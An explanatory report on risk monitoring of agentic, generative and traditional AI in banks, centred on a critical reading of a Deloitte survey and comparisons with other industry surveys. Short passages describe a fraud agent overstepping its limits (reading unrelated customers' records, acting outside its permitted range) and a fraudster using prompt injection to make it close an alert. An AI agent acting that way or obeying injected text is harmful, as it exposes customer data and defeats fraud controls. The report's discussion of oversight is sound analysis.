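# Risk monitoring of agentic AI in banks, compared with generative and traditional AI

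## What are traditional, generative and agentic AI, and what is lifecycle risk monitoring?

*Banking on trust* (2026), a survey of large banks by the consulting firm Deloitte, found that 44% monitored the risks of agentic AI across the implementation lifecycle.

Banks now run traditional, generative and agentic AI side by side, and agentic AI is the newest of the three. Traditional AI turns fixed inputs into a prediction, such as a score, a class or a forecast. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in response to a prompt. An agentic system, or agent, plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. Risk monitoring means repeatedly checking that a system still performs and behaves within the limits the bank approved and that staff still use it for the approved purpose, and acting when either is no longer true. The lifecycle is a system's whole existence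 in the bank, from the first proposal to shutdown.

### The three kinds, and where they overlap

Banks have used traditional AI for years in credit scoring, fraud detection and internal controls. A typical model learns from past cases with known outcomes (loans that defaulted, payments that turned out to be fraudulent) and applies the pattern to new ones. The techniques range from decision trees, which are fairly easy to follow, to neural networks, which are not. The Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates national financial authorities, defines traditional AI more or less by date in the glossary to its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), as the methods that came before generative AI. For monitoring, it is more useful to define traditional AI by its output, which has a fixed form, usually a number, that the bank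 can often compare with what later happened.

Most generative AI in banks runs on foundation models, which are large models that a specialist developer trains on huge quantities of data and other firms then adapt. Those that handle language are called large language models. Unlike a scoring model, a generative model can produce different answers to the same prompt on different days, and several of those answers may be acceptable.

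The Financial Stability Board describes agentic AI as systems that perform complex, extended tasks autonomously, often making decisions and acting with limited human oversight. Usually a language model selects the next step and the surrounding software carries it out through tool calls, which are requests to other systems, such as a database query, a message or a payment instruction.

These categories overlap because an agent can use the other two as parts. It may call a traditional model for a score and a generative model for a paragraph of explanation, and it inherits the weaknesses of both. In one example from the Financial Stability Board, an institution gave an agent a short, well-defined set of simple operational tasks and paired it with a language model to supply the steps. Because language models are probabilistic, the agent could still duplicate a task, do things in the wrong order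 or act outside its permitted range, and the institution barred it from financial transactions until further testing. A label such as "agent" or "chatbot" is therefore of little use in classifying a system. A chatbot that explains how to dispute a charge is generative AI, but if the bank connects the same model to the system that issues refunds, it has an agent to monitor.

### One suspicious card payment, three systems

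Suppose a customer mostly buys groceries near home, and then an online electronics shop charges £900 to their card at three in the morning.

With traditional AI, a model scores the payment for likely fraud. The score is above the bank's threshold, so the payment joins a queue for a human investigator. With generative AI added, the investigator also gets a drafted summary of the account history, earlier alerts and notes from past calls, but she still decides what to do. With agentic AI, an agent receives the alert, looks up the account, compares the device with those the customer normally uses, messages the customer, interprets the reply and blocks the card. An action log records each step, including the tool calls and the data the agent opened.

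The first two versions describe ordinary practice. According to the Financial Stability Board, banks and payment firms widely use machine learning to catch payment fraud, and some medium to large institutions use generative tools to write up financial-crime investigations. The agent in the Board's case study has much less freedom than the third version, which blocks cards by itself. It was built by a large international bank whose existing AI already monitored more than 80 million signals a day. The agent spots emerging fraud patterns and proposes new detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect. It has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier. The case study credits the agent only with helping, and gives no way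 to separate its effect from that of everything else the bank was doing.

What can go wrong depends on the version. A scoring model can flag honest payments, miss fraudulent ones, and treat some groups of customers unfairly. A slower problem is drift, a change in the system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy since the bank approved it. As fraudsters change their methods, the pattern the model learned gradually stops holding. The mistakes tend to surface because customers dispute or confirm charges, which gives the bank ground truth, the verified outcome against which it can check the score.

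Errors in a drafted summary can be harder to notice. The model may hallucinate, which means producing a confident but false statement, such as that the customer reported the card lost last week. Or it may leave out the one call that mattered. Either way the summary reads well, so an investigator with forty cases to clear may not check the records. There is also no single correct summary to compare it with. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the result considerably, and a vendor that supplies the model may change it without giving the bank adequate notice.

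The agent can make all of these mistakes and then act on them. It might block the wrong card, send account details to an old phone number, or block the right card after reading the records of a dozen customers unrelated to the case. A bank that checks only results would miss the last error, because the right card was blocked. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps, according to the Financial Stability Board, and can go wrong at any of them. A fraudster might also answer the bank's message with text written to make the agent close the alert, an attack known as prompt injection. Requiring a person to approve each block helps less if that person stops reading the cases. Deloitte warns of rubber-stamping and missed anomalies in high-volume workflows, and adds that banks using third-party agents often have little view of model updates, how the agent's memory works or how it chooses tools.

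### The seven stages of the lifecycle

There is no standard AI lifecycle. The US standards institute NIST uses four stages, and banks can draw up their own. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation draft gives seven as an illustration. It places ongoing checks mainly in the fifth stage, so what monitoring involves in the other six must be partly inferred from the draft's wider practices.

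1. Inception: the bank defines the use and assesses how important and how dangerous it is, which is when it should decide what harms to watch for and who will watch.
2. Design and development: developers choose the model, the data and the first safety controls, and they build in the logs that later checks will need.
3. Verification and validation: testers confirm that the system meets its specification and works in realistic conditions, and their results become the baseline for measuring later change.
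4. Deployment: the bank releases the system, sets up human oversight and alerts, and checks that the live version is the one it approved.
5. Operation and monitoring: staff and automated tools log activity and look for falling performance, unsafe behaviour, security problems and drift.
6. Re-evaluation: the bank asks at intervals whether the system still meets its objectives under changed conditions, using the monitoring record as evidence, and retrains or updates it if not.
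7. Retirement: the bank decommissions the system, archives or disposes of its data, and makes sure that its access to other systems has ended too.

The stages do not always run in numbered order. A bank that retrains its scoring model has to test it again, and an agent may need retesting even when no one has changed its model. The Financial Stability Board published its final text on 15 October 2026, and PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Board's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If the bank lets its card agent issue refunds as well as block cards, the earlier tests no longer cover everything the agent can do.

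### Monitoring, validation, audit and approval

According to the Financial Stability Board, ongoing monitoring is meant to confirm that a system performs well over time against real outcomes, and to catch material departures from the intended design early enough for the institution to respond. The work includes testing on fresh data, repeating the pre-launch tests, looking for drift and assigning staff to try to break the system (red-teaming). For agents, it may also include regularly assessing particular actions and their consequences. Mild concern might warrant closer monitoring, while poor results might mean updating, rebuilding or retiring the system, perhaps with its use restricted to lower-risk work in the meantime.

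Validation checks only whether the system is fit for its intended use at the time of the test. The fraud model might pass in January and be missing a new kind of fraud by June. Revalidation, which means testing and approving the system again after time has passed or something has changed, would pick this up, but somebody has to notice through monitoring that it is due.

Internal auditors review how well a team monitors its models. They do not run the daily checks themselves, because that would make them poor judges of those checks. An auditor reviewing a fraud team, for example, would want to know whether the team actually reviews its drift reports, whether anyone acted on the last bad one, and whether the thresholds were sensible when they were set.

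Human approval is probably the practice most often confused with monitoring, because it feels like very close supervision. In a "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, a person approves every decision the AI makes. An investigator who confirms each card block judges one card at a time. She cannot see that blocks in one city have doubled since Tuesday, or that she and her colleagues have accepted the last 400 recommendations unchanged. These patterns are visible only across many cases, so a bank could have a person approve every action and still have no monitoring in this sense. The Financial Stability Board accordingly suggests that institutions analyse the approvals themselves and investigate when people consistently accept an agent's recommendations unmodified.

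### Who does the checking

Most large banks divide the responsibility among three lines of defence, an arrangement much older than their use of agents. The first line is the business that owns the system. For the card agent, this is the fraud operations team, which assesses the risks of the use, runs the controls and deals with the results. The second line is the independent risk function, which includes specialists in model risk management (developing, validating, monitoring and governing models). This function challenges the first line's assessment and looks across the whole bank, so it is best placed to spot that the card agent and a lending assistant both depend on one vendor's model. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance about the work of the other two.

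The three lines are meant to keep oversight independent. The Financial Stability Board wants testing, evaluation, risk management and audit to stay functionally separate from the development team, and wants staff who took no part in the design to handle monitoring after launch. The drawback is that the people who built an agent generally understand it best, so the Board says the independent functions need enough skill and authority to mount an effective challenge. How formal the lines are depends on the institution's size and complexity, and in a small fintech they may amount to a handful of people.

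### Materiality and risk

Banks cannot monitor every system equally closely, so they rate each one on materiality and risk. A system can rate high on one and low on the other. Materiality is the system's importance to the bank's viability, critical operations and ability to meet its legal and regulatory obligations. Risk concerns the features of the system that could harm the bank or its customers, such as its autonomy, its complexity, the data it can access and the difficulty of overseeing it.

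For a traditional model, materiality and the damage its errors can do often rise together. A scoring model that screens every card payment is important and can do damage because it handles every payment. An agent can have low materiality and still be able to do serious damage. For example, the bank might start cautiously by having its agent only file closed fraud cases. This task has low materiality, and if the agent stopped working, a clerk could catch up within days. But the agent needs a login to the full customer database to file the cases, so an error or an attack could expose the data of every customer in it. The Financial Stability Board makes the same argument about agents with minor tasks and wide access. A bank that set the intensity of its monitoring by materiality alone would give this agent very little.

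Risk also has to be rated both before controls (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk). Limiting the filing agent's access to closed cases lowers its residual risk but doesn't change its materiality. Both ratings change over time. Institutions often try AI in unimportant areas first and extend it to critical ones as they grow comfortable, which is a reason to reassess at each extension as well as on fixed dates.

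### How many firms use each kind

Agents are already fairly common in finance, by firms' own account. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026, draws on 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. The adoption figures below cover the fintechs and traditional institutions, which the report calls industry respondents.

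| Share of industry respondents | |
|---|---|
| Adopting classical machine learning | 75% |
| Adopting generative AI | 71% |
| Adopting agentic AI | 52% |
| of all respondents: piloting agentic AI | 29% |
| of all respondents: scaling agentic AI or at the "transforming" stage | 23% |

So more than half of the adopters were still running pilots. Adoption of agentic AI was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%), and the figure for traditional institutions is the better guide to banks.

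It is still only a rough guide. The category of traditional institutions covers more than the large banks Deloitte surveyed, and 53% of industry respondents spend under $100,000 a year on AI, less than any large bank with a serious AI programme would spend. The labels are also somewhat unreliable. Respondents to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported wider use of agentic AI than of supervised learning, the standard method behind fraud and credit scores. Yet three quarters of them said they were adopting classical machine learning, of which supervised learning is the main branch. Some firms presumably buy a scoring model without knowing how its maker trained it, and some may call a product an agent because the vendor does.

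## How many large banks monitor agentic AI across its lifecycle?

Deloitte reported 44% for agentic AI, compared with 59% for generative AI and 61% for traditional AI. All three percentages come from one bar chart and the paragraph beside it. Deloitte did not publish the question, the answer options or the number of respondents.

It is therefore hard to know what a "yes" meant. One respondent might have said yes because the bank's policy requires monitoring of agents, another because two engineers closely watch a single pilot, and another because a team reviews the action logs of every live agent. The question may also not have been yes-or-no. For its overall governance score, Deloitte rated each answer from 1 (early-stage practice) to 5 (fully embedded practice). If the monitoring question used a similar scale, the 44% depends on which ratings Deloitte counted as a yes. "Lifecycle" also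 covers less than the word suggests, since elsewhere in the report Deloitte divides it into design, build, test, deploy and monitor, with no stage for retirement.

The safest reading is that 44% of the senior people surveyed believed their bank had some form of risk monitoring throughout the lifecycle of its AI agents, though nobody checked whether the monitoring worked.

### Who answered

The survey combined two separate exercises, with 135 respondents in total from banks headquartered in 16 countries. In an unstated month of 2026, Deloitte's AI team surveyed 24 heads of AI governance at systemically important banks, meaning banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system or a national one. In May 2026, a commercial survey company surveyed 111 senior employees from a panel covering systemically important and other large banks. The two groups filled in different questionnaires,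 and Deloitte does not say whether both included the monitoring question. The 44% could therefore be a share of 135 people, of 111, or of some smaller number.

About half of the panel (49%) were chief technology, information or digital officers, and roughly a quarter worked in risk or compliance. Many of the answers about monitoring therefore came from people who run the technology, who may view it more favorably than the staff who check it. The scores provide some evidence for this. The heads of AI governance gave their banks an average of 55 out of 100 for monitoring, reporting and evaluation, while the panel gave 66. None of the heads placed their bank at the top level of governance overall, but 16% of the panel did.

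Deloitte suggests that people close to the work are less likely to overstate how good it is. If so, the true figure for agents may be below 44%. But the heads scored organisational structure 20 points higher than the panel did, so they were not harsher about everything. The two groups' answers may also differ because they worked at different banks.

The survey sample is less global than Deloitte's term "global banks" suggests. Of the 135 respondents, 93 worked for banks with headquarters in Europe, 24 for banks based in the United States, four for banks in China and three for banks in Japan. None worked for banks based in Africa, Latin America, India or the Middle East. Danish and Swedish banks accounted for 46 respondents, more than a third of the total.

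Another problem is that at least 27 of the Danish and Swedish answers would have to come from systemically important banks, because only 19 respondents in the entire survey came from banks outside those categories. Denmark and Sweden have far fewer systemically important banks than that, so either several colleagues answered for the same bank or some of the size labels are wrong.

Both could be true, because the published method doesn't rule out repeat answers and Deloitte warns that respondents identified their own size categories. Deloitte also reports that the largest bank in its revenue analysis had annual revenue of under US$4 billion, while the biggest global banks take in tens of billions. That analysis left out some panel members, including those with the highest revenues, so a few larger banks may be missing from it. Still, most of the panel seems to be made up of banks much smaller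 than "systemically important" would suggest.

Deloitte is inconsistent about whether it surveyed people or banks. Its survey appendix describes 135 respondents, but its methods appendix refers to "all 135 banks". *AI este folosită tot mai mult în bănci*, an article about the findings in the Romanian business outlet Capital, makes the stronger claim that 135 banks answered.

### How far off could the 44% be?

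Suppose for a moment that the 135 answers were independent and came from a random sample of large banks. The usual margin of error would then be

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 135) ≈ 0.084,

or about 8 percentage points either way. The 95% interval would be 36% to 52%. (If someone repeated such a survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure.) Even under these kind assumptions, the survey could not tell us whether a majority of large banks monitor their agents.

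The sample was not random. The survey company sought people in particular senior jobs, and Deloitte does not explain how it chose the 24 heads of AI governance. People who agree to a survey on AI governance may well work at banks that take more interest in it, which would push the figure up. A margin of error does not account for this bias, and a larger sample would not remove it.

Repeat answers from the same bank would also make the estimate less precise. At the extreme, if every bank had supplied three people and colleagues always agreed, the survey would contain only 45 independent answers, and the interval would widen to between 29% and 59%. The real effect is probably smaller, since colleagues do disagree, but no one can calculate it without knowing how many banks took part.

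### Is monitoring of agents really less common?

The difference between 61% for traditional AI and 59% for generative AI is about three people out of 135, too few to be meaningful. The 15-point drop from generative to agentic AI is more notable, at about 20 people.

Testing this drop properly requires paired data, meaning each respondent's answers about both kinds of AI. The published percentages are only totals, and very different sets of banks could produce them. Suppose that out of 100 banks, 59 monitor generative AI and 44 monitor agents. All 44 might also monitor generative AI, with the other 15 yet to extend their monitoring to agents. Or 30 banks might monitor both kinds, 29 only generative AI and 14 only agents. In the first case, monitoring spreads from older systems to newer ones in a fixed order. In the second, some banks monitor agents without monitoring generative AI, so that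 order doesn't hold for them.

The uncertainty in the 15-point drop also depends on the overlap. Assuming 135 independent respondents, the 95% interval for the drop would be about 9 to 21 points if every bank that monitored agentic AI also monitored generative AI, and about −1 to 31 points if almost no bank monitored both. In the second case, the drop might be due to chance. But so little overlap would be very surprising, because a bank that monitors its agents has usually had to think about the language models inside them. The drop is therefore probably more than sampling noise, at least if the sample was roughly random. It is less certain that the drop reflects a gap in protection, because some of the banks may have had no agents to monitor.

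### How many of the banks had agents?

A bank that reports no monitoring of AI agents may have no agents to monitor, in which case it has no problem to fix. Deloitte acknowledges that fewer banks may have adopted agentic AI than generative or traditional AI, but it does not adjust the 44% for this or say whether banks without agents answered the question.

If banks without agents did answer, and all said no, the figure for banks with agents would be higher than 44%. If 60% of banks had agents, for example, it would be 0.44 / 0.60, or 73%. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

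| Share of banks with agents | Implied monitoring among those banks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 79% | 56% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 44% | 100% |

Adoption surveys do not show which row is right. In Moody's *From slow to smart*, nearly four in five banks, and close to 90% of large global ones, reported using agentic AI. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) puts the figure at 41%, based on a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude and the software companies SAS and Microsoft. That is lower than the figure in the table's bottom row, which would mean that more banks monitor agents than use them. The most likely explanation is that the 41% covers agents used in decision-making, while Deloitte's respondents may have counted agents that do other work, pilots, or monitoring set up before they had any agents.

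The same correction applies to the comparison with generative AI. If every bank used generative AI, its 59% monitoring rate would not change, and the corrected rate for agents would match it if about 75% of banks had agents (44 divided by 59). At the adoption rate from Moody's, a small gap would remain. At 60% adoption, banks with agents would be more likely to monitor them than generative AI. However, if Deloitte asked only banks with agents, no correction is needed and more than half of those banks lack lifecycle monitoring.

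Paired answers would also let Deloitte limit this comparison to banks that run all three kinds of AI, and it presumably has the data to do so.

### Monitoring is weak for AI in general

Deloitte's survey also asked at which stages banks had mandatory governance controls, without separating the kinds of AI. The share with such controls was 72% at design, 66% at build, 68% at test and 69% at deployment, but 55% at monitoring. Banks were therefore more likely to require controls before a system went live than afterwards, which suggests that weak monitoring is not limited to agents.

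When asked how they monitor live systems, 41% of respondents said they checked key risks continuously against set thresholds, and 13% said they had near-real-time monitoring connected to the bank's wider risk systems. Another 29% said they relied on periodic checks in separate parts of the bank, and 16% on basic manual checks. These answers also combine all three kinds of AI, so the 41% could include a bank that continuously monitors its fraud model but does not monitor its agents at all.

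Deloitte reports that 72% of banks have recorded less than half of their AI use cases in a central register, which is more alarming, if true. A risk team cannot monitor an agent it doesn't know about, so such a bank could honestly report lifecycle monitoring and still miss most of its AI systems.

Yet Deloitte also reports that the average share of use cases in the register is 68% at systemically important banks and 73% at the others. These numbers cannot all be correct if they measure the same thing. If 72% of banks had registered less than half of their use cases, the average could not exceed 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 100%, or 64%, even if the other 28% had registered all of theirs. Deloitte may have swapped its labels, since an average of around 70% would fit with 72% of banks having registered more than half. It may also have used different questions. The 72% is not safe to quote until Deloitte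 explains the difference.

There is similar confusion over the best-known result after the 44%, that only 13% of banks reach the top level of AI governance. The levels come from an index with 41 indicators in five pillars, which cover a bank's AI policies, division of responsibility for AI, controls, staff skills, and monitoring and evaluation of its systems. Deloitte averages a bank's scores on a scale of 1 to 5 and converts the average linearly to a scale of 0 to 100, so an average of 3 becomes 50. Banks scoring above 80 are "optimised", the top level, and those scoring 25 or below are "ad hoc", the bottom one. The levels between them are "rudimentary" and "established".

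| Level | Main text | Methods appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 13% | 20% |
| Established | 36% | 54% |
| Rudimentary | 41% | 13% |
| Ad hoc | 10% | 14% |

The appendix is supposed to cover all 135 banks, but its counts add up to 110. That is close to the size of the panel, so Deloitte may have left out the 24 heads of AI governance. However, the main text's separate breakdown for the panel does not match the appendix either. In both versions, most banks fall short of the top level, but the share in the bottom two levels is 51% in the main text and only 27% in the appendix.

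Nearly two-thirds of respondents said their current governance did not adequately manage how their bank was using AI. This result may be more useful than the index because it is simpler and because people have little reason to exaggerate their own employer's shortcomings.

### Are AI incidents in finance rising?

Deloitte argues that weak governance is already costly, citing mainly a count of incidents from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The summary and second chapter of Deloitte's report describe this count differently.

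Deloitte claims in its summary that financial services had more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In chapter 2, it counts 247 incidents by May 2026, 20% more than in the same period of 2025, which implies about 206 in that earlier period. Deloitte's search of the OECD data ended on 27 May, and at the same pace the first half of 2026 would finish with about 300. The summary would then be right only if 2025 had fewer than about 100 incidents in its last seven months, after about 206 in its first five. That is very unlikely, especially as Deloitte's chart of annual totals up to 2025 has a scale reaching 450. The 20% rise is the more credible claim, but Deloitte's *AI Governance in Banking*, a web page promoting the study, repeats the one in the summary.

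The summary also claims that financial services has more reported incidents and hazards than any other industry. Chapter 2 makes the weaker claim that finance has had one of the fastest growth rates, and puts its share of the 2025 total at 5.2%. A share that small would be odd for the leading industry.

The OECD data behind Deloitte's totals are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software collects news stories about AI and language models sort them, but the OECD does not independently verify the stories. Deloitte's totals include both "incidents", in which AI led to actual harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. The OECD also changed its sorting method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older entries, which may account for some of the nearly eightfold rise in finance that Deloitte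 reports between 2022 and 2025.

Many of these events may have nothing to do with a bank's own AI. Of the 20 latest entries on OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in mid-November 2026, three were labelled as finance, and better monitoring of a bank's agents would not have prevented any of them. One was about North Korean hackers who used deepfake videos to steal cryptocurrency. Another was a warning about cyberattacks in Indonesia, with no reported harm. The third was about how much the world economy depends on investment in AI.

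OECD's *AI-Driven Fraud Surges Amid Governance Gaps in Global Financial Sector* (2026) lists as a hazard a survey by the company Zango AI on weak AI governance, although, according to the entry's explanation, there was no specific incident. Publicity about poor governance can therefore raise the count that consultants cite as a consequence of poor governance.

More news coverage of AI will also produce more entries. TIME makes this point about the AI Incident Database, a separate collection that volunteers help compile, and the OECD says incidents in its own monitor have fallen as a share of all AI news. The counts are a poor measure of whether banks' own systems are causing more harm, but none of this shows that AI in finance is getting safer.

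### Does better governance raise revenue?

Deloitte also claims that a bank scoring 10 points higher on the governance index would increase its revenue 10 percentage points faster. A bank with US$500 million in revenue that would otherwise grow at the survey's average of 10% would add US$100 million in a year instead of US$50 million.

This comes from a regression on 87 banks from the panel. The outcome is ln(1 + revenue growth), and the coefficient on the index is 0.010, so 10 extra points are associated with an increase of about 0.10 in the outcome, or roughly 10% more revenue. The regression controls for the headquarters country, the number of employees, the bank's age, and the number of business areas (out of ten) in which it has fully implemented AI. The standard error is 0.005, so the data are compatible with almost no effect or with an effect twice as large as estimated. The model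 explains little of the variation in growth, with an adjusted R² of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. The scores have a standard deviation of about 23 points. If the estimate were right, a bank scoring that far above average would grow by more than 30% a year, and neither governance paperwork nor AI makes a bank grow that fast.

Part of the explanation may be that the growth figures are forecasts. Deloitte measured growth from each bank's latest reported annual revenue to its expected revenue the following year, and respondents supplied both numbers. An optimistic executive might rate the bank's governance highly and also predict a good year, which would create a correlation even if governance had no effect on growth. Deloitte also rescaled some revenue figures that seemed to be in the wrong units, raised some that were implausibly low, and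 dropped the top and bottom 7.5%.

Causation may also run the other way, since a bank whose revenue is growing quickly can afford a head of AI, a larger risk team and better monitoring tools. Good managers might also produce both faster growth and better governance. Deloitte acknowledges these possibilities in its appendix, and notes that a one-off survey cannot follow a bank as its governance improves. But in a graphic in the main text, it claims that "lifting AI governance will lead to revenue growth of $100 million".

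The regression also fits badly with Deloitte's explanation that good governance raises revenue by letting a bank use AI more widely. The regression already holds the spread of AI across business areas constant, so wider use cannot explain the extra growth. The coefficient on the spread of AI is also practically zero.

Deloitte has better evidence for a link between governance and wider use of AI. Across the 111 panel answers, a score 10 points higher on the index was associated with about 0.65 more business areas where AI was fully implemented, and this result is much less likely to be due to chance. It is still unclear whether governance leads to wider use or the reverse, since a bank that uses AI in more departments has more reason to write policies and hire people to oversee it.

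Deloitte sells help with these problems. In August, a month after publishing the bank survey's results, it expanded a range of services that includes governance frameworks, AI risk assessments and model validation (Help Net Security, *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption*, 2026). This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the summary, which states the claims about incidents and revenue most strongly. It is a weaker reason to doubt the 44% figure, which Deloitte could most easily defend by publishing the survey question and the number of banks behind the figure.

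## Do other surveys find the same gap?

Many surveys find weak monitoring of AI in finance, but only one besides Deloitte's bank survey compares agents with other AI, and its gap is much smaller. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that 42% of its respondents in financial services monitored AI applications and 38% monitored agentic systems. The difference is four percentage points, compared with 15 between generative and agentic AI in Deloitte's survey. The New Relic figures come from its 2026 forecast for the sector, as reported by Under30CEO, a business advice site.

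The other surveys either treat AI as a single category or ask only about agents. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, which FT Longitude conducted for SAS and Microsoft. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) covers 230 US banking professionals, from community banks to institutions with over $50 billion in assets. IBM (2025) surveyed 100 officers in risk, compliance and validation. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Financial Services Industry* (2026), which is separate from the bank survey, draws on responses from 573 finance leaders in a larger cross-industry study. It gives a figure for the governance of agents but no matching figure for older kinds of AI.

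| Survey | Date | Who answered | What it measured | Result | Does it separate agents from other AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic, via Under30CEO | 2026 | 278 IT and engineering professionals in finance | Monitoring in place | 42% for AI applications, 38% for agentic systems; 22% run agents with none | Yes |
| FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, via IT-Online | October 2026 | 300 banking leaders | Real-time drift monitoring; defined kill switches | 19% have the monitoring; 42% lack the switches | No |
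| Wolters Kluwer | April 2026 | 230 US banking professionals | The area of AI incident response where the bank is least prepared | 38% chose regulatory reporting, 34% kill switches | No |
| Deloitte, cross-industry | August–September 2025 | 573 finance leaders | A mature model for governing agents | 23% | Agents only |
| IBM | 2025 | 100 risk, compliance and validation officers | Real-time risk control of the highest-risk uses | 25% | No |

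Only New Relic's row has two figures that a reader can sensibly subtract. The gap between Deloitte's 23% and another company's figure for AI in general would mostly reflect differences between the two questionnaires.

### Why is New Relic's gap so small?

The four-point gap amounts to about 11 of the 278 respondents. As in Deloitte's bank survey, whether it could be due to chance depends on how many respondents monitored both agents and AI applications. Assuming a random sample, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 2 to 6 points if everyone who monitored agents also monitored AI applications, but would include zero if one respondent in eight monitored only one of the two.

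New Relic's wider study covered 2,575 people worldwide, and its figures were 47% for AI applications and 44% for agentic systems. In a random sample of that size, a three-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance unless most respondents monitored only one of the two. So there is probably a small gap among the firms New Relic reached.

The New Relic and Deloitte figures for agents are close (38% and 44%), but those for other AI are much further apart (42% and about 60%). New Relic's gap is small mainly because its respondents reported so little monitoring of other AI.

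The most likely reason is that New Relic asked engineers. Its survey is about observability, which means collecting logs, response times and error messages from running software to see what it is doing. A risk team might review a fraud model's accuracy every month and report the results without using the engineers' tools. Deloitte's respondents could count this as monitoring, while New Relic's might not know it happens. Few banks have had time to build a similar routine for agents, so it would matter less who answered questions about agents.

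The mix of firms may matter too. The previous edition of the survey included fintechs, insurers, investment firms and credit unions as well as banks, according to Express Computer's *Costly outages push financial services firms to double down on observability*. Many of these other firms lack the model-risk specialists that a large bank has.

The two categories also overlap because an agent is an AI application. An engineer who monitors one could reasonably say yes to both questions, which would bring the two percentages closer. Monitoring agents may also take engineers only modest extra work, since software that already records every call to a language model can often record an agent's tool calls too. Deloitte asked about risk monitoring across the lifecycle, which requires more than recording calls.

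New Relic's figures are hard to compare between editions. Its *$1.8 Million Per Hour* (2026), published in January, reported that half of financial services companies used AI monitoring, six points more than a year earlier. The newer edition reports 42% for AI applications. The figure across all industries fell too, from 54% to 47%. Firms in every industry are unlikely to have switched off their monitoring within a year, so New Relic probably changed the question, perhaps when it began to count agents separately. The January edition also had only 156 respondents in finance, so chance alone could explain the drop in that sector.

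### How many firms leave their agents unmonitored?

New Relic found that 22% of financial firms run agents with no monitoring. This figure is arguably more useful than the gap, because a low monitoring rate might just mean that many firms have no agents, while every firm in the 22% runs them.

Under30CEO does not make clear whether the 22% is a share of all respondents or only of those with agents, so there are two ways to fit it together with the 38%:

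- If both are shares of all respondents, 38% + 22% = 60% of firms have agents, and 38 / 60, or 63%, of those firms monitor them.
- If the 22% is a share of firms with agents, the other 78% of those firms monitor them, and 38 / 0.78, or 49%, of all firms have agents.

In both cases, most firms with agents monitor them. Both calculations assume that a firm monitors all of its agents or none, though a firm might monitor only some. The same correction for AI applications would probably be smaller, because more firms have them. If 90% of firms had them, 47% of those firms (42 / 0.90) would monitor them. On these assumptions, the gap would reverse, and firms would be more likely to monitor their agents than their other AI.

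Respondents expect the uncorrected gap to grow. Of those in finance, 83% expect to be monitoring AI applications within a year and 75% expect the same for agentic systems, a gap of eight points. These are only plans, and some of these firms may not yet have an agent.

### How good is monitoring of AI in general?

FT Longitude's figure of 19% is the share of banks that monitor drift in real time, so the other 81% could include banks that check every night, every quarter or never. Real-time monitoring is also more useful for some models than for others. A bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower will repay, so real-time monitoring of a credit model can detect a change in the applicants but not a loss of accuracy. Banks learn sooner whether a card payment was fraudulent, and criminals adapt quickly, so a delay in checking a fraud model does more harm. IT-Online also reports that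 AI influenced departmental decisions at least monthly in only 53% of the organisations. In the rest, a monthly check might be often enough.

Two other surveys found similarly low rates of real-time or near-real-time oversight. In IBM's survey, 25% of risk officers said their bank managed its highest-risk uses with real-time controls, and 13% of respondents to Deloitte's bank survey reported near-real-time monitoring. The questions differ, but it is reassuring that the figures from all three surveys fall between 13% and 25%. Another 41% in Deloitte's survey reported continuous checks, which some people would also call real-time monitoring, so the figures are low only by a demanding standard.

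Several of FT Longitude's other results sound worse than they are:

- 92% of respondents said their bank had at least one large language model that someone had developed or was running outside formal governance. One stray pilot is enough to put a bank with hundreds of well-governed systems in this group.
- Only 36% continuously retrain or update their models. That may be sensible, because a bank that changed its credit model each week would have to validate it each week.
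- 18% have "fully operational, embedded" governance processes. The remainder includes banks that are nearly there.
- 26% have no dedicated policy for AI model risk. This is more worrying, though some of these banks may cover AI in their general policy on models.

In a Wolters Kluwer survey, 27% of bankers picked continuous monitoring and performance management as the control most in need of strengthening, just behind fairness and bias controls at 29%. For AI from outside vendors, 35% said ongoing monitoring and drift detection was the hardest risk to manage, the most common answer. Bankers still worry about monitoring AI that they have used for years. They ranked fraud detection models first among detection systems for risk of drift, false positives or governance trouble.

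Weak monitoring also occurs outside finance. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports that 56% of the 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering surveyed by Cisco's Splunk business could not measure things like the quality of a language model's responses. In Dynatrace's *New Global Report Finds Enterprises Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point*, 51% of 919 leaders responsible for agents named the technical difficulty of managing and monitoring them at scale as a barrier to using them in production. If New Relic is right, finance is behind other industries by five points for AI applications and six for agents.

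### Do 72% of banks lack kill switches?

Wolters Kluwer did not ask banks in its survey whether they had a kill switch, a mechanism that lets people halt or restrict a running system. American Banker nevertheless reported the survey under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

Wolters Kluwer asked respondents in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. Regulatory reporting for AI failures was the most common answer, chosen by 38% (87 people), followed by kill-switch protocols at 34% (79 people). The remaining 28% chose either customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks.

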